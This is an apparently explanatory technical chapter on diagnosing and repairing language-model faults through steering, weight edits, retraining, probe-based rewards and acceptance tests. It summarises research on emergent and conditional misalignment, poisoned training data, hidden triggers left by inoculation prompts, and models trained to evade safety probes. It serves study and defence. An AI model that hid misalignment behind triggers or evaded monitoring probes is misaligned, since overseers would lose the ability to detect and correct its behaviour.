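Switching a latent off by clamping it to zero can give a different result from projecting out its direction. Take two overlapping features, A along (1, 0) and B along (−0.5, 0.87), with A active at 4 and B at 2. The activation is (3, 1.74). Clamping A to zero subtracts (4, 0) and leaves (−1, 1.74), which is B's contribution and gives a reading for B of 2. Projecting out A's direction leaves (0, 1.74), where the reading for B is only about 1.5. Clamping preserves B better here, but only if the autoencoder has measured A's strength correctly.

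An engineer can also change the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector w by a number s strengthens the neuron, weakens it, or switches it off:

w′ = sw

This changes everything the neuron adds to the stream. A narrower edit changes only the part that lies along one direction u:

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

| Operation | Size of the change on a token | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | The same on every token | While the software applies it, unless the engineer stores it in the model as a constant |
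| Project out a direction | Depends on the current reading | While the software applies it |
| Clamp a latent | Depends on the latent's current strength | While the software applies it and also runs the autoencoder |
| Scale a neuron's output weights | Proportional to the neuron's activation | Until someone changes the weights again |
| Edit one direction in the output weights | Proportional to the neuron's activation | Until someone changes the weights again |

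Edits to a running model are easy to undo and can apply to only some requests, whereas edits to the weights need no special software.

### Choosing the strength

Too much steering produces repetitive or meaningless text. One reason is that a transformer rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the original contents keep 93% of their normal size when the vector is 0.4 times as long as the activation, 71% when it is equally long, and 32% when it is three times as long. Steering also disturbs every feature whose direction overlaps with the added one.

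Engineers therefore look for the strongest setting that keeps the text coherent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured strength relative to the typical size of activations at the layer. They screened latents at 0.4, then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on the best ones and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of responses were incoherent. That limit is reasonable for testing whether a latent causes a behaviour, but few developers would accept it in a product.

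Another approach is to give each response a single score for both the effect and the quality of the text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, rate how clearly a response expresses the target concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F), each from 0 to 2, and combine the ratings as follows:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0. A response with full expression but partial relevance and fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. One with partial expression but full relevance and fluency scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, so the gentler setting scores higher.

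Changing a steering vector's strength may change which behaviour it produces, as well as how strongly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer for separate tasks but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show how often difference-of-means vectors would, though Hewitt sees no reason to consider those more natural. Ong and colleagues used differences of means and found that the relationship between strength and effect was close to linear within the range that left the text intact. An engineer should still test a vector at the exact strength intended for use, and test two steering repairs together before using both.

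### A repair written into the weights

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines, a problem noted in its documentation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at mathematics by editing its weights without using gradients. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) explains what Astra did.

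Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version that loops. The difference between their average activations gave a loop direction u. Astra then applied the last formula above to the MLP output weights in two layers. With α = 1, the edited neurons no longer add anything along u. With α = 6, a neuron that used to add 2 units of "looping" subtracts 10. Astra tried several versions on training problems:

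| Edit to the two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every neuron, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every neuron, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every neuron, α = 3 | 48% |
| The 64 neurons per layer that add most to looping, α = 6 | 55% |
| A random direction | 12.5% |

Astra's last version, with 64 neurons per layer, changed 0.016% of the model's weights. It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had tuned the edit on mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, so the repair is incomplete. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The edit removes an obstacle to an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one.

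The edited neurons push against looping in proportion to their activation. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the edit is therefore equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. It also reports that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's real output did.

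Barry shows how to choose the neurons without trial and error. Let h be the list of neuron activations on a token, and let v be the amount of u that the edit adds per unit of each neuron's activation. The aim is to find the smallest changes v that satisfy two conditions:

v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second keeps the edit almost inactive elsewhere. No v met every condition, so Barry's program penalised violations. The program took a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and worked about as well, scoring 51.7% on MATH-500 against 50.9% for Astra's in the same tests. The method should also work for other faults, taking the first set of tokens from failing runs and the second from good runs.

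Barry reports that an ordinary steering vector has the same effect, so the advantage of editing the weights is convenience. An engineer whose model has this fault should also try penalising repeated tokens during generation, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

### The misaligned persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

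To measure the fault, a grader checked answers to 44 prompts for malicious or unethical content. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for one trained on subtly wrong health advice and 0% for the original GPT-4o.

To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the 44 prompts through the models from before and after the bad training and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly.

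The strongest of the ten latents was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data, it was active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent, or the "misaligned persona" in OpenAI's summary of the work. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

Adding the latent's direction made 57% of the original GPT-4o's answers misaligned. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made responses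 incoherent or cut them short.

These experiments show that the latent helps cause the fault but is not the whole cause. On a broader set of tests, steering the original model with the latent produced illegal recommendations 54% of the time but no factual errors. The eight tested models that had been fine-tuned on bad advice made factual errors 61% to 92% of the time. Suppressing the latent may therefore stop a model from suggesting crimes but not from giving wrong advice.

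Ordinary fine-tuning was a strong alternative to steering. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, and misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on the secure examples did. A developer who knew about the fault could have fixed it this way without finding the latent. The latent was more useful as a warning, because its activation rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

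### The assistant persona

A fault can also come from a feature that has become too weak. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most after the same bad training. Strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. Strengthening the one that had fallen most worked best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. The other latents that reduced misalignment also increased incoherence.

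Many of the useful latents respond to advice and explanations. The best one, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Suppressing these latents in the original model caused only limited misalignment, so OpenAI describes them as protective features and the misaligned persona latents as active drivers. An engineer who tested only whether a latent could cause misalignment would have rejected some of the best latents for repairing it.

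Restoring the assistant persona seems the better of the two repairs, since it worked in all the models and kept the text coherent. It will probably also change the model's style. In OpenAI's comparison, strengthening the latent gave "clear, neutral, practical advice", while suppressing it gave creative and whimsical answers. A developer should therefore check that the repaired model can still write fiction.

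### Replication in open models

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicates OpenAI's results in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training them on bad medical advice. The researchers searched dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for directions similar to the difference between the average activations of the good and bad models. They measured each candidate's effect by steering with it on 32 multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer.

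The replication found latents for villains, cruelty, manipulation and sarcasm. The latents with the largest effects were mostly in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen. Switching off ten hand-picked latents in one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers in both models and left the text coherent, but some misalignment remained.

Most of the labels resemble those in GPT-4o, which makes it less likely that the persona latents are peculiar to one model or dictionary. But in Llama, the ten latents also became stronger after training on good data, though less so than after training on bad advice. An engineer who looked only at the faulty model would have blamed the bad advice for the whole increase, when part of it was a general effect of training.

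### Steering on new inputs

A steering direction often works beyond the examples used to find it. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that some directions trained on one example changed behaviours such as refusing requests and making up information across many inputs.

Steering that works on average can still fail on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varied greatly between inputs, even among prompts like those used to make it. Some vectors also failed after reasonable changes to the wording of the prompt. If steering improves 70 responses by one point each and worsens 30 by one point each, the average gain is 0.4 points even though 30% of the responses got worse. Engineers should report the share of responses an edit makes worse as well as its average effect.

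Some behaviours hardly respond to steering. Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction for each of 67 behaviours in three open models. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed their target behaviour. The other 15 to 20 did not, even though the researchers had chosen a layer where steering generally worked well.

Yang and colleagues tested whether steering in English carries over to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For most methods, the target concept appeared about as often in the other languages as in English. But responses lost more relevance to the instruction under 11 of the 13 methods, and more fluency under 9. Measuring only whether the intended change still occurs on new inputs would therefore miss the main problem.

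### Side effects

An early Anthropic study, *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., October 2024), steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one example from the appendix, the model completes a sentence about a nurse at different strengths of a "gender bias awareness" feature. Moderate steering factors, from −5 to 5, did little harm to the model's general ability, but performance fell outside that range. Even within the range, a feature could have effects its label did not suggest. For example, steering "gender bias awareness" also changed the model's score for age bias.

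Ong and colleagues have since measured side effects more systematically. They steered each of 67 behaviours at five strengths and had another model score every response for all 67, which took about 128,000 responses per model. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to see how much steering one changed the other.

Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The number of behaviours affected varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to show more initiative affected 36 other behaviours, and steering its detection of harmful intent affected 9.

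Steering tended to make the model either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. An engineer who steers against flattery, for example, should check whether the answers have also become shorter. But about half of the side effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern, so checking length and detail is not enough.

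A common way to predict the side effects of steering is to compare directions, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, but side effects depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways.

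Ong and colleagues offer a better forecast, which needs no steered runs. They learn from ordinary text how a change at the steered layer affects a later layer, then use a probe for each of the other behaviours to predict whether steering will increase or decrease it. The method gets the direction right for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flags. These predictions can help an engineer decide which tests to run first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the tests.

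Steering towards a harmless goal, such as a particular style of writing, can unintentionally weaken refusals, so safety behaviour needs its own tests. Strengthening refusals can have side effects too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering refusal features in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model made it harder to manipulate into harmful answers but could lower its scores on general benchmarks.

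### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench, published in 2025, compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second, while steering with sparse autoencoder latents was not competitive.

Arad and colleagues replied later that year that steering had performed poorly partly because of which latents were chosen. As with the two "green" features, a latent that is active on texts about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with trained methods. In its search for the misaligned persona, OpenAI had likewise chosen the final latents by steering with them.

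Yang and colleagues widened the comparison in October 2026 with SteerScope, which tests 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. AxBench had checked for only two kinds of side effect, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. SteerScope also covers knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. The table gives some results for the smaller model, using concepts that apply to ordinary text. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scales, and the last column compares the gain in overall score in the four other languages with the gain in English.

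| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
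| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts the strength for each token, expressed the concept more strongly than either prompt but reduced relevance more. When all side effects were combined, no steering method on either model had a stronger effect than the better prompt without also doing more damage. The difference of means, the easiest direction to compute, was weaker than prompting and more harmful. Prompt quality also matters, so a fair comparison requires effort on the prompt as well as on the direction.

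The two methods based on sparse autoencoders had an overall gain below 0.1, which was too small for them to be included in the full table. This does not refute Arad and colleagues, because SteerScope chose latents by their association with a concept or their ability to detect it, not by their effect on the output.

Neurons are another source of directions. The neurons that steered about as well as trained methods in Shone and Dunlap's experiments did so through their fixed output vectors, which are already in the model's weights and need no training. Prompting is still the best-performing method.

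Both benchmarks, however, mostly measure how well a method makes a model express a concept it would not otherwise mention. Prompts are good at this because developers train models to follow instructions. Removing a fault is a different task. A model stuck in a loop, for example, may not be able to obey an instruction to stop. An engineer can also adjust the strength of steering gradually, which is hard to do with a prompt. The benchmarks are a good reason to try a carefully written prompt first, but engineers still need to compare prompting and steering on the fault they want to repair.

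## Using what was found to retrain the model

An engineer can use the diagnosis to change the training data or the training signal, and let ordinary training change the weights, instead of editing the model directly. This is often the better choice when bad training examples caused the fault, as when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. It also suits faults that involve too many components to edit one by one. The retrained model needs no special software to run, but retraining requires access to the training process. Ai2, which publishes the whole training pipeline of its Olmo models, argues that such access lets researchers test which part of training produced a behaviour instead of guessing.

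### Fine-tuning on good examples

The baseline remedy is to fine-tune on good examples. In OpenAI's emergent misalignment experiments, fine-tuning on a small set of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues report that this took 35 training steps and that the remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. On a broader set of tests, every misaligned behaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

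Those tests may have missed part of the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. Mixing the good and bad data had the same result. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt had this coding format and less than 0.4% of the time without it.

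In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The ordinary recipes included no safe fish recipes, so they didn't correct the model on the subject where it had learned to do harm. OpenAI's best result came from secure code, which does match the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used general conversation, so they don't show that matched examples would fail in the same way. An engineer who uses this remedy should therefore know which data caused the fault, to choose good examples and write test prompts that resemble the bad ones.

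### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

An influence function estimates how a model would have differed if one training example had counted slightly more. Let ∇φ be the gradient of some measured behaviour φ with respect to the weights, ∇L(z) the gradient of the loss on example z, and H a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss:

influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Engineers usually choose the loss on one test answer as φ, but the top-ranked training examples then often share the answer's wording rather than its behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the activation's reading along a direction v, such as a direction for "evil". The paper tests both methods on a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy laws. The usual method linked the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food,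 while the concept-based method linked it to text about criminality and historical oppression.

They also derive two cheaper approximations. With a(x, y) for the activation on prompt x and training response y, and y′ for the response the model would already give:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Suppose one training response scores 3 for "evil" and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 2.8, while for another prompt the scores are 2 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, even though that example would teach the model little that it doesn't already do. The projection difference subtracts the model's score from the training response's score, giving 0.2 and 2, so it ranks the second example higher. It is slower than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own responses. For 1,000 examples, the vector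 filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142, and the full method 1,170.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, then removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again. Their full method reduced misalignment more than ordinary influence functions did. The vector filter was competitive when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely when they were different, for example when training on mathematical mistakes had made the model "evil".

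They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. A repeat of this experiment should also include training on a random 5%, because a smaller dataset may do less harm whichever examples it contains.

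### Predicting what a dataset will teach

The same tools can find a fault before training begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) studies preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. Training on this data makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. The researchers run both responses through a sparse autoencoder, group latents that tend to be active together, and look for groups that are more active in the chosen responses. They use these groups to predict what the model will learn.

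To test the method, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs used for the Olmo models. The predicted changes in behaviour closely matched the actual ones (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of these kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both comparisons used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

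The search found faults that the developers probably did not intend to teach. Training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this to pairs in which the chosen response goes along with such a request because it is presented as fiction. The model also learned to invent web links on sensitive subjects and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics.

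To stop a model learning such behaviours, an engineer can remove the responsible examples or change the reward. With r for the original reward, s for a feature-based score of how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ for the strength of the correction:

r′ = r − λs

This is called reward shaping. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing examples can only stop the model from learning from them, while a large λ can push the model further in the desired direction than the original data would.

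Correcting one behaviour often changed others. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model against a single formatting habit, such as bold text, the model's use of emojis and tables usually changed too. Training with scores based on sparse autoencoder latents had smaller side effects but reduced the target habit less.

Faults limited to one kind of prompt were harder to fix. The researchers tried to prevent four of them, including the invented links and the praise for bad physics. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and the model still invented some. Another of the four was an unwanted kind of fan fiction. The researchers removed examples of it from the data, but training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found many more examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, so cleaning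 only the latest dataset may not be enough.

### Taking a concept away during training

Sometimes no training data separates the right behaviour from the wrong one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier is trained to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Nothing in these examples shows whether the task is to recognise profession or gender.

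Their method, SHIFT, finds the features behind the classifier's answers, has a person judge which are irrelevant to the task, and ablates those. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and its circuit contained 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. After ablating these features, they could also retrain the classifier on the same one-sided data, because it could no longer rely on them. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

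| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time, so SHIFT with retraining nearly equalled a classifier trained on balanced data. It used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. The result is impressive, but the model was tiny and had only two answers to choose from. For larger models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that does the same task with fewer features and much less computing time.

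Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to generated text. During fine-tuning, it projects directions for the unwanted concept out of the model's activations. The model then can't use the concept to fit the training data, so training is less likely to strengthen it. The engineer stops the ablation once training ends.

### Supplying the trait instead

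Preventative steering instead adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 for persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for traits such as flattery. Suppose ordinary training would raise a model's flattery reading from 1 to 5 to match the training data. If steering supplies those 4 units, the model can fit the data without changing, and its reading is still 1 when the steering stops.

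In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi tested preventative steering while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 recent facts. Learning these facts also made the model invent facts more often. Preventative steering kept it from inventing them more often than it had originally, and the model answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. Steering the model after training, strongly enough to reduce invented facts by the same amount, lowered its accuracy to 37%.

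*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that preventative steering also unexpectedly raised accuracy on a harmless question-answering task, from about 41% to 49%. The researchers could not fully explain why.

Chen and Arditi checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found almost none. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also measured responses to harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering against invented facts cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 61% to 22%, but the model still invented facts 94.6% of the time. Training on the bad data weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may have mainly prevented some of that damage. Steering against flattery raised the success rate in the same model from 8.2% to 11.9%, though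 safety improved slightly on another benchmark. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these tests. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may be why the trait was harder to suppress.

Inoculation prompting is the baseline to compare with preventative steering. It supplies the trait in words, through a training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the engineer leaves this request out after training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in nine experiments where the data taught both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered some of the best trade-offs among existing methods. The paper's own method, which supplies the trait through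 a small, removable set of trained weights, did better on average than both of these and CAFT, but the margins are uncertain.

Inoculation prompting worked poorly when the model could not or would not show the trait on request. It was among the weakest methods in three such experiments, including ones on hate speech and a cipher the model didn't know, while preventative steering did well in two of the three. Engineers therefore have a good reason to use the model's internals for traits that a prompt can't bring out. Inoculation prompting can also leave hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite.

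### Features as rewards

Feature readings can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-scoring responses more often. This is useful when judging each response would otherwise be expensive. For example, a larger model may have to search the web to check whether a response contains a made-up fact.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire retrained Gemma-3-12B-IT with a reward based on probes of its own activations. They asked it questions from LongFact++, about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in the answers, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce those labels. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma writes a correction or retraction, and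 two further probes score what it wrote. The reward combines that score with checks that the text is readable and on topic.

The probes cost about $3,800 to run over the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost an estimated $344,000, about 90 times as much. According to Goodfire's own summary, the full system reduced made-up claims by 58% on 999 held-out prompts.

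Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Using the probes and corrections with the original model, without retraining, gave a reduction of about 31%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model failed to resolve 42% of those.

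Prasad and colleagues also checked for side effects. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed about the same, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without corrections in the text, the retrained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply become more cautious. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the retrained model's answer 50.9% of the time. With corrections in the text, however, the number of claims fell to 59.1, and in rare cases repeated or severe corrections made the answer break down.

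Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final scores, so any mistakes it makes consistently would affect both. The researchers also checked samples by hand, which reduces this concern.

### When training defeats the signal

Training a model against an internal signal may remove the signal without changing the behaviour. Suppose a probe measures "this claim is false" along the direction (1, 0), and training penalises high readings. The model could stop making false claims, or it could represent the same information along (0, 1), where the probe reads zero. Both changes improve the reward, but the second leaves the fault in place and makes the probe useless for monitoring.

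Models are capable of this kind of evasion. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained Gemma-2-9b-it to evade probes for harmless concepts when a trigger was present, and the model then also evaded safety probes it had never encountered. Because the training was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often evasion would develop by accident.

Bhalla and colleagues saw a milder version in ordinary preference training. They tried to strengthen refusals by steering along a refusal direction while the model trained on the chosen responses. Afterwards, steering along that direction had less effect on refusals. A direction recomputed from the trained model also had less effect, though the drop was smaller. They suggest that the data rewarded the opposite behaviour, so training pushed the model to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the behaviour the data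 rewarded, worked better.

A signal can also fail without any evasion, because it only correlates with success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this in a robot controller whose sparse autoencoder features were associated with task outcomes. Choosing actions with much higher feature scores did not make the robot more successful.

Goodfire's main safeguard was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, so the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, which is one reason for the extra checks on readability and relevance. After training, the probes selected good corrections about as well using the new model's activations as using the original's, although this comparison used only one training run. Prasad and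 colleagues take these results as evidence that, in their setting, learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe. They acknowledge that further training might change this.

Using the signal to choose data before training, as the vector filter does, puts less optimization pressure on the signal, because training does not reward the model for changing the reading. If an engineer uses a probe as a reward, it makes sense to keep other probes out of training and to check the model's behaviour without relying on its activations.

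## Testing an edit before relying on it

The same acceptance tests work whether the engineer clamps a latent, rewrites a weight or retrains the model. Before running them, the engineer freezes the edit and writes down the thresholds for passing. For example, at least 95% of the failing prompts must now succeed, and no more than 1% of other answers may get worse.

The engineer then runs the original and edited models on the same prompts and counts the regressions, which are answers that were right before the edit and wrong after it. An overall score can hide regressions, because the answers the edit corrects offset the ones it breaks. If a model picks its tokens partly at random, some answers will also go from right to wrong between two runs of the same model, so it helps to run the original twice to measure how often this happens without an edit.

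### What to test, in order

The list below puts the easiest and most decisive tests near the top. If the fault persists on held-back cases, there is no reason to run the rest.

| Test set | What failure looks like | Published benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-back cases of the fault | The fault persists on topics that played no part in finding the feature | CounterFact or zsRE for facts; a new fault needs its own set |
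| 2. Rewordings | The fault returns in a paraphrase or another language | CounterFact's rephrasings; SteerScope for languages |
| 3. Logical consequences | The model states the new fact but still reasons from the old one | RippleEdits |
| 4. Similar cases that must not change | The new answer spreads to neighbouring subjects | CounterFact's similar subjects |
| 5. General ability | Scores fall in unrelated fields | MMLU, MATH-500, IFEval |
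| 6. Safety behaviour | The model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones | HarmBench for harmful requests; XSTest for harmless ones that sound harmful |
| 7. Long free-form output | The text repeats itself, invents details or drifts back to the old answer | LongFact++ |
| 8. Multi-step tasks | The model misuses a tool, loses track or stops early | τ-bench, which simulates customer service |

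Rewording is a particular risk for edits that act through a sparse autoencoder, because switching off a feature does nothing on a prompt where that feature is inactive. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording in five open model families. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average overlap was equivalent to keeping between 5 and 14 of the 20, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. The dictionaries explain only part of this change, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

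To check whether an edit has damaged general ability, the engineer needs benchmarks on which the original model does well. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a model that starts at 27% has little room to fall, and the test can't detect damage.

Multi-step tasks come last because they take a lot of compute, but they can expose damage too small to see in other tests. If an edit raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 1% per step, the difference is barely visible on single questions, but the share of 50-step tasks the model completes falls from 95% to 61%.

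### Controls

Editing random features shows how much of the improvement any disturbance of the same size would have produced. The engineer picks random features that are active on the same prompts and scales each change to move the activations as far as the real edit does. If the real edit were no better than a random one, it would beat all of 19 random edits only 1 time in 20. In the repair of the looping Qwen model, a random direction produced only a small part of the gain, so the choice of the loop direction mattered.

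Repeating the edit at a different layer tests whether the fault was in the layer first edited. If the edit works just as well at the other layer, as ROME edits usually did, its success is not evidence of where the fault was.

Neither control shows whether the edit was worth making. To find out, the engineer needs to compare the edit with the best available prompt and with a model fine-tuned on the same examples that led to the feature. The prompt writer should also see those examples, and should have as many attempts to improve the prompt as the engineer had to improve the edit.

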